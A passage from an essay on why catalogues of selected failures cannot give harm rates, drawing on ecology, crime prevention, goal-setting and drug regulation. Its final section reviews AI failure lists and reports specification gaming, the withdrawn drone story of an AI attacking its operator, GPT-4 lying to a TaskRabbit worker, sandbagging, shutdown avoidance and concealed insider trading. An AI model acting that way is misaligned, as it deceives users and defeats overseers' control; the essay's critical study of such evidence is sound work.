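| Hinz and colleagues | Separate releases against weeds | Any attack on a native or useful plant | Earlier reviews, theses, unpublished reports and researchers | 122 of 1,517 | 8.0% |
| Suckling and Sforza | Agents released against weeds | Any recorded feeding on another plant | Published reports, to May 2012 | 43 of 512 | 8.4% |
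| Hinz and colleagues | Agents released against weeds | Any attack on a native or useful plant | Earlier reviews, theses, unpublished reports and researchers | 60 of 457 | 13.1% |
| Pearson and colleagues | Published case studies of species introduced or eradicated | Any unintended outcome | Worldwide literature | About 40 of 111 | 36% |

The rate of side effects depends heavily on the threshold for harm. With the same agents and the same search, Suckling and Sforza's rate is almost eleven times as high when any feeding counts as harm as when only a decline in population does.

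Searching harder also raises the rate, but apparently by less. Hinz and colleagues found an attack rate about one and a half times Suckling and Sforza's for nearly the same set of agents, and part of that gap comes from their different definitions. The rate also depends on the unit, and their own figure drops from 13.1 to 8.0 percent when they count releases instead of agents. Novak's team counted each species once, however often people had moved it, which may hide a great many releases. *Translocation as a species conservation tool* (1989) reports nearly 700 translocations of native birds and mammals a year in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, most of them game species.

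The lowest and highest rates in the table both concern conservation, so a difference between fields can't explain the gap. Novak's team started from a list of species, looked for serious harm and assumed there was none if they found no record of it. Pearson and colleagues started from studies in which somebody had examined the effects, and counted mild effects too. Neither rate is wrong, but quoting 0.1 percent or 36 percent as "the" risk of moving species leaves out how the cases were chosen and which effects were counted.

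### Harm that nobody measured

A complete list of interventions provides their total number, *N*, but researchers still have to find the harmful cases. If the true rate of harm is *p*, a fraction *d* of harmful cases is reported, and there are no false alarms, the recorded rate will be about *p* × *d*. The true rate is then about twice the recorded rate if half the harmful cases are reported, and about ten times the recorded rate if a tenth are.

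For translocations, *d* may well be low. Lewanski, Linderoth and colleagues (2025) write in *Translocations contribute to population rescue in an imperiled woodpecker* that monitoring after a translocation is often inadequate for understanding what happened. Their own long-term study found substantial benefits for the woodpeckers, so closer monitoring does not always reveal harm. But they studied the species people wanted to save, and the harm can fall on a different one, as the Alabama darter case showed.

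People who monitor interventions closely find surprises even in successful ones. The return of wolves to Yellowstone National Park is one of the best-known successes in conservation. According to a paper in the Revive & Restore issue, the official forecast was correct for 78 percent of the 51 outcomes that two biologists later examined. The roughly 11 outcomes that it got wrong or missed were not necessarily harmful, but a review that records only losses of biodiversity would not show them.

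Researchers often measure only the outcome an intervention was meant to produce. *Assessing evidence on the impacts of nature-based interventions for climate change mitigation* mapped studies of measures such as restoring forests and changing farming methods. Only 32 percent of the articles examined any outcome besides the effect on climate change, and few of those covered both ecological and social effects. A side effect on local incomes could occur at every site, and most of these articles would not report it.

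Research on the unintended consequences of health interventions is also scarce. *The unintended consequences of COVID-19 mitigation measures matter* (2021) attributes this partly to a lack of agreement about how to study them. Evaluators can take the main outcome from the programme's stated aim, but they can measure a side effect only if someone has thought of it first.

Records can also overstate harm. Another paper in the Revive & Restore issue checked an international database of invasive species. The database listed 35 species as possible threats to native species through interbreeding, but cited direct evidence of interbreeding for only 16. This paper, too, belongs to a collection that argues for more intervention, but the check is easy to repeat. If some recorded harms are false, *p* × *d* underestimates the recorded rate, and correcting only for missed cases would exaggerate the danger.

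### Harm that takes decades

Mesquite had been growing in East Africa for about twenty years before people recognised it as a serious pest. The American Fisheries Society gives a similar example from Portugal, where an invasive acacia changed the soil of coastal dunes. The changes were detectable ten years after an invasion but much more obvious after twenty. The society also warns that a new disease may take years to become detectable.

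A count made too early will record such cases as harmless. Hinz and colleagues tried to avoid this by leaving out agents first released after 2008, because there had probably been too little time for attacks to occur or for anyone to publish them. Among the remaining agents, the share that attacked other plants fell from 18.2 percent for those released up to 1960 to 9.9 percent for those released between 1991 and 2008. Better screening probably explains much of the fall, but the newer agents had also had several decades less to attack other plants. The decline is also not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.061).

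Evaluators of crime prevention programmes commonly stop follow-up after 6 or 12 months, according to Welsh and Rocque. McCord followed participants in the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, an early delinquency prevention programme, for thirty years. The programme became one of the best-known examples of an intervention that harmed the people it was supposed to help. It isn't among the 22 harmful results because none of the 15 reviews included it.

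An apparent harm can also disappear with longer follow-up. Three years after a programme for disruptive boys in Montreal, mothers reported more delinquency in the treated group, though the boys and their teachers did not. Much later follow-ups found no harmful effect. Welsh and Rocque therefore used the latest follow-up for every study, which is sensible, but for many programmes that follow-up was still at a year or less.

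### What zero or one harmful case can show

Even with perfect monitoring, chance limits what a count can establish when harm is rare. Suppose researchers check *n* interventions and find no harm. The true rate need not be zero, since they may have been lucky. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time is the solution of

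(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 harmless cases, the upper 95 percent bound on the rate is about 1 percent. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 harmless cases.

By this rule, several of the clean records above are very weak evidence that side effects are rare. Hinz and colleagues found no attacks on other plants in South America, but biologists had released only 14 agents there, so the upper bound is 3/14, or about 21 percent (19 percent by the exact equation). That is well above the worldwide rate of 13.1 percent. None of the 20 evaluations of mentoring found harm, but the true rate could still be as high as about 15 percent, roughly the rate for boot camps. None of the 57 evaluations of cognitive-behavioural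 therapy found harm, which gives a more useful bound of 5 percent.

The American translocations had one harmful case rather than none, so the calculation is slightly different. At the lower limit of the 95 percent interval, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of finding one or more cases among 1,014, and at the upper limit there would be a 2.5 percent chance of finding one or none. The interval runs from about 0.0025 percent to 0.55 percent, or from one species in 40,000 to one in 180. Even if the reviewers missed nothing, the true rate could be more than five times the 0.1 percent they found.

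The interval accounts for chance but not for missing observations. Suppose that biologists had looked properly for damage after only 100 of the 1,014 species were moved, and that the darter was among those 100. The other 914 would provide no evidence of whether moving species causes harm. One harmful case in 100 gives an interval from about 0.03 percent to 5.4 percent, with an upper limit ten times as high as the one based on all 1,014 species.

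## What a selected list of cases can and cannot establish

A catalogue can't supply a harm rate, but it can still be good evidence for other claims.

One sound case disproves any claim that something never happens. For instance, Amazon's developers ran pointless tasks to improve their place in a ranking, which disproves the claim that only cash rewards backfire. A second case of the same kind adds little unless the first turns out to be false.

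To show how a harm came about, a researcher needs evidence for each step and has to rule out other explanations. Ruling them out is easiest when the harm rarely has any other cause. Food companies had little reason besides the 2021 labelling law to start adding sesame to products that had never contained it, so the law is almost certainly the cause. But rats can multiply in any city with new sewers, so a rise in their numbers after a bounty would be weak evidence that the bounty caused it.

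### Eight entries from 10 harmful cases or from 200

Suppose that people carry out *N* interventions of some kind, that a share *h* of them do serious harm, and that each harmful one has a chance *r* of getting into the catalogue. On average, *N* × *h* interventions do harm, and a fraction *r* of those become entries:

expected number of entries = *N* × *h* × *r*

If 1 percent of 1,000 interventions do serious harm and compilers pick up 80 percent of the harmful cases, the catalogue should have 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 8 entries. If 20 percent do serious harm and compilers pick up only 4 percent of those cases, it should also have 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.04 = 8 entries. A reader who sees eight entries can't tell whether this kind of policy does serious harm once in a hundred times or once in five.

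Growth in the list is also weak evidence that policies have become more harmful. An increase from 8 entries to 16 could instead mean that more people have started posting examples online.

Eight true entries do set a minimum. At least 8 of the 1,000 interventions did harm, or 0.8 percent, but there is no corresponding maximum. Even the minimum depends on the stories being true. If each harmless intervention has a chance *f* of getting into the catalogue by mistake, the formula becomes

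expected number of entries = *N* × [*h* × *r* + (1 − *h*) × *f*]

With *f* at 0.8 percent, a thousand harmless interventions would also produce eight entries, all of them mistaken. The Fort Benning bounty would be one of these mistakes if acorns rather than the bounty caused the increase in pigs.

In principle, comparing two catalogues could show how many harmful cases both have missed. Ecologists count the fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see how many fish in a second catch have marks. Suppose one compiler lists 20 harmful bounties, another lists 15, and 5 are on both lists. The first compiler found a third of the second's cases, so the first list probably contains about a third of all harmful bounties. That would make the total about 60, with about 30 missing from both lists.

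The method works only if the compilers searched independently, but compilers of unintended consequences mostly repeat the same stories. Copying increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If two lists contained the same 20 copied cases, the estimated total would be 20, however many cases both had missed. The method also estimates only the number of harmful cases, *N* × *h*, so the number of interventions would still have to come from another source.

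### When one more entry should change a belief

A collection that includes successes as well as failures can be more informative, provided that readers know how strongly it favours failures. Let *r*<sub>harm</sub> be the reporting rate for harmful cases and *r*<sub>safe</sub> the reporting rate for harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, the share of failures among the entries should be

*h* × *r*<sub>harm</sub> / [*h* × *r*<sub>harm</sub> + (1 − *h*) × *r*<sub>safe</sub>]

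Suppose a reader thinks the harm rate is either 1 percent or 20 percent, with equal probability, and the collection then gains an entry describing a failure. The reader should multiply the odds in favour of 20 percent by the share of entries expected to be failures at that rate, divided by the share expected at 1 percent.

| How much likelier compilers are to report a harmful case than a harmless one | Share of failures if the harm rate is 1% | Share of failures if the harm rate is 20% | Factor by which one more failure multiplies the odds of 20% |
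|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| 10 times | 9% | 71% | 7.8 |
| 100 times | 50% | 96% | 1.9 |
| 1,000 times | 91% | 99.6% | 1.1 |
| They report only harmful cases | 100% | 100% | 1 |

If compilers report successes and failures equally, one reported failure should raise a reader's confidence in the higher of two possible harm rates from 50 to 95 percent. If compilers are a hundred times as likely to report a failure as a success, that confidence should rise only to about 66 percent. In a catalogue of unintended harms, it should stay at 50 percent, because a new entry would describe a failure whatever the harm rate.

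In a collection skewed toward failures, a success is more informative than another failure. If compilers are a hundred times as likely to report a failure as a success, an entry is about 13 times as likely to describe a success when the true failure rate is 1 percent as when it is 20 percent. One report of a bounty that worked could therefore shift the estimate of that rate more than several new failures.

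The number of entries can also be informative, but only to a reader who knows *N*, the number of bounties offered, and *r*, the share of harmful ones that are exposed. If a government had offered 1,000 bounties and journalists exposed 80 percent of the harmful ones, we would expect about 8 entries at a 1 percent rate of harm and about 160 at a 20 percent rate.

It may be simpler to choose the cases before finding out how they ended. An auditor could pick ten bounties at random from old government budgets and investigate each one. If all ten were harmless, the odds would shift by a factor of about 8 towards the 1 percent rate, whereas ten more entries in a catalogue of failures would not shift them.

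### What failures have in common with successes

People also use catalogues to work out why interventions fail, usually by looking for what the failures have in common. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which means studying only cases where the outcome they want to explain occurred. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), Barbara Geddes used well-regarded studies from her field to test how this affects the conclusions.

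In one of Geddes's examples, scholars had studied fast-growing countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that these governments all kept tight control over workers, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored labour repression in developing countries from 1 (unions were free and strikes fairly common) to 4 (unions were illegal or fully controlled, strikes never occurred, or violence against workers was severe). She then compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982.

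Labor repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth in East Asia but only 7 percent across the developing world, where the relationship was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed their workers just as often as fast-growing ones, but hardly anyone had studied them for this purpose. Geddes didn't claim to have disproved the theory, since her test left out everything else that affects growth.

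Choosing cases on some basis other than their outcome can still select them by outcome, as the East Asian result shows. East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year, against 1.0 percent in Africa, so choosing countries by region also meant choosing them by growth. Studying every pest bounty with its own Wikipedia article would repeat the mistake, because bounties that worked rarely get an article.

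Geddes also examined *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), in which the sociologist Theda Skocpol traced the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions partly to military threats from abroad. Skocpol had compared these countries with some that had no revolution, but not to test this part of her argument. Geddes looked at Latin American countries whose villages and landowners roughly fitted Skocpol's other conditions. She found eight cases in which such a country lost a war and was invaded or lost territory. Only one, Bolivia's defeat in 1935, led to a revolution within twenty years. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without any such defeat. This is only a rough test, because Geddes did not pick the countries at random and chose the twenty-year limit herself. Still, foreign threats look much less decisive once the seven defeats without a revolution are included.

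Her last example is from Hirschman, who appears in this subject mainly as a critic of other people's selective examples. He argued from Chile's history that rival groups would eventually learn to stop pushing up prices. His study ended in 1961, when inflation had dropped from 33 percent to 10 percent in two years, but figures up to 1972 suggest that 1960 and 1961 were unusual years. A story about a failed policy can mislead in the opposite way if it stops at the worst moment, before anyone could correct the mistake.

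The same reasoning applies to the claim that optimizing for a stated target harms whatever the target leaves out. Most of the policies in the catalogues had a stated target or reward, but so did the projects that won the Edelman prize. Finding a target in most of the failures is therefore no evidence that targets cause failure. We would need to know whether interventions with targets fail more often than similar ones without them.

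Geddes still considers case studies chosen by outcome useful. She calls them "ideal for digging into the details" of how something happens and says they can suggest causes to test. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, also take the bias seriously, but they warn that arguments about it sometimes get bogged down in misunderstandings over what the outcome is. Arguments about whether policies "backfire" often have this problem, because some people mean perverse effects and others mean any side effect.

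### The quarrel over goal-setting

In 2009, management researchers had a public and rather bad-tempered argument about how much weight selected cases deserve. Two psychologists, Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, had spent decades showing that people perform better with specific, difficult goals than when told to do their best. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) accepted that hundreds of experiments supported this, but argued that managers overused goals and that researchers had largely ignored the harm.

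"Goals Gone Wild" opens with a short list of cases in which goals led to harm. In the early 1990s, the retailer Sears gave its car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour, and staff throughout the company overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. Sears's chairman admitted that the goals had created an environment in which "mistakes did occur". The paper later describes how employees of the disk-drive maker MiniScribe shipped bricks to customers to meet a shipping target.

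The Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end crash, is the case that best fits the worry about stated targets. Ford wanted a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds and sold for under $2,000, and Ordóñez and colleagues say the company met these goals at the expense of safety. They add that executives calculated that lawsuits over Pinto fires would cost less than fixing the design.

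The Pinto's fuel tank was vulnerable, but that last detail is at best embellished. The law professor Gary Schwartz pointed out in 1991 that the famous calculation came from a document Ford had sent to the federal safety regulator. It concerned fuel leaks in rollovers of American vehicles in general, and used the regulator's own figure for the value of a life.

Even if every detail were true, these cases would have the problem Geddes described. If 90 percent of large companies set ambitious targets, and targets had no effect on scandals, about 90 percent of the companies with scandals would still have ambitious targets.

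Ordóñez and colleagues had better evidence than the disasters, though, because some experiments included a comparison group. In one by Staw and Boettger, students proofread a paragraph with both grammatical mistakes and obvious errors of content. Students with an explicit goal to correct one kind were less likely to correct both than students told only to do their best. In another, by Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2002), people solving anagrams were more likely to misreport their results if they had a goal, especially if they had just missed it.

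Locke and Latham (2009) answered in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?*, where they accused the critics of "treating anecdotes as evidence" and of behaving like "reporters with an axe to grind". They wrote of the cheating experiment, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?"

In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) replied that they had deliberately chosen evidence that was not typical, because most experiments on goals had given participants no opportunity to cheat or take dangerous risks, and had not measured whether they neglected other work. They agreed that anecdotes cannot prove what caused the harm, but thought they can suggest what researchers should study.

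Locke and Latham were right that a handful of scandals cannot show how often goals do harm, but their own evidence couldn't show it either. Even a thousand experiments provide no reason to think that cheating is rare if nobody in them is able to cheat.

Ordóñez and colleagues also softened their claim a little. Their original article argued that "in many situations, the damaging effects of goal setting outweigh its benefits", which is a claim about how often the harm occurs as well as how large it is. In the rejoinder they said they had only meant to argue that "the possibility of systematic harm" deserves more attention. Their evidence supported this weaker claim well but gave almost no support to the original one.

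Latham and Locke (2009) replied again in *Science and Ethics*, whose subtitle concerns what should count as evidence against goal-setting. Later research has at least addressed a narrower question. Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019), in *Reconceptualizing goal setting’s dark side*, report that goals for learning led to less unethical behaviour than goals for achieving a result, without reducing performance. A manager can use such a finding without knowing how many companies have had a scandal.

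### How drug regulators use reports of harm

The rejoinder compares goal-setting with Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks. Drug regulation is a good comparison because regulators can use reports of harm even when they don't know how many people took a drug unharmed.

The FDA publishes a quarterly list of drugs with possible new risks, which its staff find by searching its database of harm reports. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that the agency lists a drug because it has found a "potential safety signal" and is evaluating it, not because it has concluded that the drug carries the risk. The agency may then decide that the drug is not associated with the risk and do nothing. Otherwise it may change the label, restrict how doctors use the drug, gather more data or take the drug off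 the market.

One common way to find a signal is to compare shares of reports. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 reports about a new drug mention liver failure (5 percent), against 1 percent of the reports about all other drugs. The ratio is 5, which is high enough to deserve a closer look. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many people took the drug. Even if doctors report only a tenth of all problems, the ratio stays the same as long as that fraction is the same for every drug and every illness.

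A ratio of 5 doesn't mean the drug makes liver failure five times as likely. A news story about liver failure could prompt more reports of it, and a drug that causes few other problems will have a high share of liver reports for that reason alone. An FDA draft guidance therefore treats reporting rates separately from incidence rates, and covers follow-up methods such as epidemiological studies, patient registries and surveys.

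How much individual reports can prove depends on how common the illness is among people who never took the drug. In 1961, fairly few reports were enough to implicate thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took, because hardly any babies were otherwise born with such severely shortened limbs. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so reports of heart attacks in patients taking Vioxx could not have shown whether the drug caused them.

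Controlled trials settled whether Vioxx raised cardiovascular risk. In a large trial published in 2000, 0.4 percent of patients taking Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1 percent of those taking an older painkiller. Some people argued that the difference might arise because the older drug protected the heart. Then, in 2004, a placebo-controlled trial found 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients per year with Vioxx, and 0.78 with placebo. Ordóñez and colleagues mention "some experimental evidence" but mainly describe a company ignoring anecdotes, although the 2000 trial was at least as important a warning.

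Policy-makers could treat catalogue entries as signals too. In 1877, Bombay's officials used rumours of snake breeding as a reason not to raise the reward. If they had followed the regulator's approach, they would have sent somebody to the villages to look. A weak story can justify a cheap inquiry even when it can't justify changing the policy, and the inquiry might produce a case worth putting in the catalogue.

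### Comparing failures with uneventful cases

Researchers who want to know why some interventions fail can pair each failure with a similar intervention that caused no trouble. For example, they might pair a bounty that backfired with one from the same decade and region that offered a similar payment for a similar animal. They can then check whether the suspected cause is more common among the failures.

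Suppose someone has collected 20 such pairs of failed and uneventful bounties and suspects that bounties backfire when people can easily breed the animal. In 8 pairs, both animals are easy to breed or neither is, so those pairs don't affect the estimate. In 10 pairs, only the animal in the failed bounty is easy to breed, and in 2 pairs, only the animal in the uneventful one is. Easy breeding is therefore estimated to multiply the odds of failure by 10/2, or 5.

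This still doesn't give the base rate. If 1 percent of bounties on hard-to-breed animals backfire, about 5 percent of those on easy-to-breed animals do. If the first figure is one in 10,000, the second is about five in 10,000. But a government choosing between two designs for a bounty may only need to know which is riskier.

Twelve useful pairs are a small sample, and the comparison can also mislead if the suspected cause affects which failures people hear about. For example, a rat farm makes a better story than an accounting error. If compilers prefer stories about breeding, breeding will look more dangerous than it is, even if the researcher chooses the uneventful cases perfectly.

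Suitable comparison cases are hard to find. Gisselquist's *Paired Comparison and Theory Development* notes that political scientists often find the rules for choosing cases impossible to follow, and commonly admit that they chose theirs for practical reasons and worked out the comparison afterwards. Seawright and Gerring's *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (2008) observes that researchers often rely on background cases that they never formally study. Someone who says that the Hanoi rat bounty was badly designed must have a better bounty in mind, and could start by naming it and checking how it turned out.

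England and New Zealand both set waiting-time targets for hospitals. Staff gamed the target in New Zealand, but Kelman and Friedman found no sign of gaming in England, so a waiting-time target alone doesn't always lead to gaming. The two countries differed in too many ways for this one comparison to show what does lead to it, but a dozen more such comparisons would narrow down the possible causes.

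### Rare harm can still outweigh common benefits

Caution may be needed even when serious side effects are rare, because the harm may be much larger than the benefit.

Suppose that each intervention produces 1 unit of benefit, and that one in a hundred also causes 150 units of harm. A hundred interventions then produce 100 units of benefit and 150 of harm, an average net loss of 0.5 units per intervention. People would be better off without any of these interventions, even though 99% of them succeed.

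If each intervention gains *G*, and a share *h* of them also lose *L*, the average result is *G* − *h* × *L*. It is positive only if *h* is below *G*/*L*, which here is 1 in 150, or about 0.67 percent. Locke and Latham's question about what is typical was therefore not quite the right one. Ordóñez and colleagues were arithmetically correct when they noted in their rejoinder that one large harm can outweigh many benefits. But whether it does depends on how often such harms occur. If only one intervention in a thousand lost 150 units, the average would be a gain of 0.85 units.

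Precautions also use resources. Suppose inspecting every plan beforehand prevents 80 percent of the disasters but uses 0.3 units per plan. The expected loss from disasters falls from 1.5 units per plan to 0.3, so the average result is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3, a gain of 0.4. If inspections used 0.8 units per plan, they would still reduce the average loss from 0.5 units to 0.1, but abandoning the interventions would be better. If disasters happened only once in a thousand times, inspections would save 0.12 units per plan, less than the 0.3 units they use even in the first example.

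Experience can be a poor guide when the harm is rare and large. If one intervention in a hundred causes such harm, there is about a 60 percent chance that the first 50 will all go well. People who saw 50 gains and no losses would probably carry on. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below the break-even point of 1 in 150, they would need about 450 harmless cases in a row.

A catalogue is at least some help in estimating *L*, because its better entries describe how bad the damage was. But compilers prefer dramatic cases, so the average loss in a catalogue will usually be larger than the average loss among all harmful interventions. Multiplying the catalogue's average by a rate from another source can therefore overstate the risk. For example, multiplying the share of weed-eating insects that feed on any other plant by the damage from the cactus moth would greatly exaggerate the danger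 of releasing another insect.

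## Lists of AI failures and what they leave out

Three of the best-known catalogues of AI failures are Victoria Krakovna's list of specification gaming, a collection of anecdotes about evolving computer programs, and the AI Incident Database. People cite all three as evidence of how AI goes wrong, but their compilers used such different rules that few cases would qualify for every list.

### What gets a case onto each list

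*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that meets an objective as written without achieving the intended outcome. For example, an AI system playing the video game Q*bert found a bug that made the platforms blink and earned it millions of points. Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, put a list of 30 examples online in April 2018. She took them from several earlier lists, and readers later submitted another 20. She accepts only cases that are clearly hacks, which excludes systems that simply performed badly or found a surprising but legitimate solution.

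Her rule also excludes many side effects. A robot that cleans a room as asked but breaks a vase has achieved the intended outcome, so it has not obviously gamed anything. The worry about omitted variables is largely about side effects like this.

The list has helped Krakovna in her research to distinguish systems that exploit a badly designed objective from systems that exploit a mistake in implementing one. She also uses it to answer people who respond to a single example by saying that the designer could just have closed that loophole. That response is harder to defend after 50 examples. This is a reasonable use of a catalogue because she is arguing that many kinds of loophole exist, not that AI systems usually find one.

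The anecdotes come from researchers who evolve programs by scoring a population of candidates, copying the best ones with random changes, and repeating the process. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for stories through the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 first-hand accounts as a "greatest hits" collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. The stories had to be surprising but did not have to describe failures. Two of the collection's four categories cover scores that rewarded the wrong thing and programs that exploited bugs. The other two cover solutions that were better than expected and solutions that resemble those found in nature.

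Most of these stories had never appeared in print, because researchers saw the surprises as a nuisance, fixed the bug and ran the experiment again. The field's journals therefore included too few failures, while the collected anecdotes leave out uneventful experiments altogether. Lehman and colleagues say the stories highlight "how common and widespread such surprising results are in practice". The anecdotes support "widespread", since they represent the work of more than 50 researchers, but not "common", because nobody knows how many experiments those researchers ran without a surprise.

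The AI Incident Database covers harm outside the laboratory. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), it held more than 750 incidents, based on over 3,000 published reports. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) give editors five questions to ask about a case: whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped cause the event, whether somebody suffered harm or narrowly escaped it, and whether the evidence is adequate. The editors record allegations and do not rule on whether they are true.

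Their guide normally excludes thought experiments, errors that stay inside testing, and security flaws that nobody has exploited. The Q*bert bug would be left out because it harmed nobody. Editors also usually leave out faults that a system's own safeguards catch. They can record a near miss if a worker cuts the power to a dangerously moving robot just in time, but they usually record nothing if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. That makes sense for a database of harm, but anyone who wants to know how well built-in safeguards work would need to count those cases.

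Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent rich countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and reporting in English, and they warn researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates. Even the count of harmful events is uncertain, because editors can file a new event as a "variant" of an earlier one if the system, causes and harms are similar.

Comparing the lists would not show how many cases they all missed. Krakovna drew on Lehman's collection, so those two lists are not independent, and the database covers a different kind of event.

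### The neural network that learned the weather

In the usual version of the tank story, the US Army trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It classified every picture in the first set correctly but did no better than chance on a new set. The photographer had taken all the pictures of tanks on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

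Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story from several decades, including one about pigeons that a man remembers hearing in 1984. The versions differ in almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. The network relies on clouds, shadows, the time of day or differences in how the film was developed. The researchers discover the mistake within hours, or only when robot tanks start firing at nothing.

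The earliest printed version of the tank story Gwern found is in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. The article, as quoted in jefftk's *Detecting Tanks*, introduces the story as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the study of neural networks). Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book that year in nearly the same words, but left out "legend".

In 1962 and 1963, Laveen Kanal and a colleague at Philco-Ford did build a system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs, and Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote in 2013 that he had attended a talk on such a system about half a century earlier and had suggested that the network was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones. Gwern thinks people repeated this suggestion until it was being reported as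 a finding.

Fredkin may well have heard a talk about Kanal's system, though nobody has shown that he did. If he did, he was probably wrong about the system, because the Philco-Ford team, according to its 1962 report, put its photographs through a filter that removed the overall level of brightness.

On the scale used earlier for the pests and the nails, the network's failure is alleged without proof. Gwern goes further and calls the story "definitely not real as usually told". The missing records are weaker evidence against the story here than they were in Delhi, because the Army classified the reports and a real failure could have stayed secret. But secrecy would not explain why nobody who tells the story can name the researchers or the laboratory.

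Gwern also found a newer story that was being distorted in retelling. A 2017 article described a network that was supposed to tell wolves from dogs but learned to detect snow. But in the original experiment, the researchers had deliberately trained a bad network to see whether people would notice the flaw.

The underlying problem is real, and researchers have measured it. Gwern cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, who trained programs on one collection of images and tested them on another. One program's accuracy at recognising cars fell from 57 percent to 36 percent. The loss was large, but the program did not become useless as the network in the story did.

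### The drone that attacked its operator

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference. Willison (2023) quoted the society's summary on 1 June. In his account, a drone had to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human operator made the final decision on each attack. Training had taught the drone to prefer destroying the missiles, so it attacked the operator, who kept getting in the way. According to PolitiFact's summary of the rest of the account, trainers taught the drone not to kill the operator, and it instead destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

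The next day the society added a notice saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson told Full Fact that the service had run no such simulation (*The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*, 2023).

The story therefore belongs in the lowest grade, as an invention. It is an unusual one because Hamilton, who first told it in public, was in a position to know. The Air Force also had an obvious reason to deny it, and Full Fact could not check which simulations the Air Force had run or find out who devised the thought experiment. But Hamilton was the only known source, and no evidence remained once he withdrew the claim.

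Hamilton added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that this was "a plausible outcome". People defend the cobra story the same way, and the defence works equally well here if the story is only meant to explain a mechanism. It does not show that a trained drone would behave this way. The drone would have to attack its operator at some point in training, and then score better for having done so. A simulation could have tested both conditions, which is why the story seemed important when people thought somebody had run one.

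### What the ape researchers did not count

The sharpest criticism of anecdotes in AI research concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers do not want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

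Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned 132 signs, became famous for signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her trainers did not work out how often such a pair of signs would turn up by chance. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

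Summerfield and colleagues think studies of scheming have similar faults: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and conclusions that go beyond the results. One example is the report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. By the standard applied to the cobra story, this one is documented but embellished, because people who repeat it seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model.

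In a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues object that the result could be explained by something more ordinary, the tendency of models to follow instructions. They make a similar point about models that avoid being shut down after receiving two conflicting instructions. Researchers could test whether shutdown matters by giving a model an equally contradictory pair of instructions about which dessert to recommend. If the model wavered just as much, the contradiction would mostly explain the original result.

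These objections are strong against claims about how often models scheme but weaker against claims that they can, because one sound case is enough to show that it is possible. In one experiment, a model managing a fictional stock portfolio traded on an insider tip and then concealed this from its manager. The researchers called the result an "existence proof" and declined to say how likely the behaviour was in practice. A contrived scenario can be a legitimate test, since engineers also test equipment under conditions they hope never to meet, but quoting the result as a forecast of ordinary behaviour is misleading.

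Summerfield and colleagues also rely on selected examples. They say that studies "often" lack controls and concede that not every complaint applies to every paper, but they do not count how many papers have each fault. They advise researchers to report how often a behaviour occurred and under what circumstances, and following that advice themselves would have improved their case.

### Rates from studies that count every run

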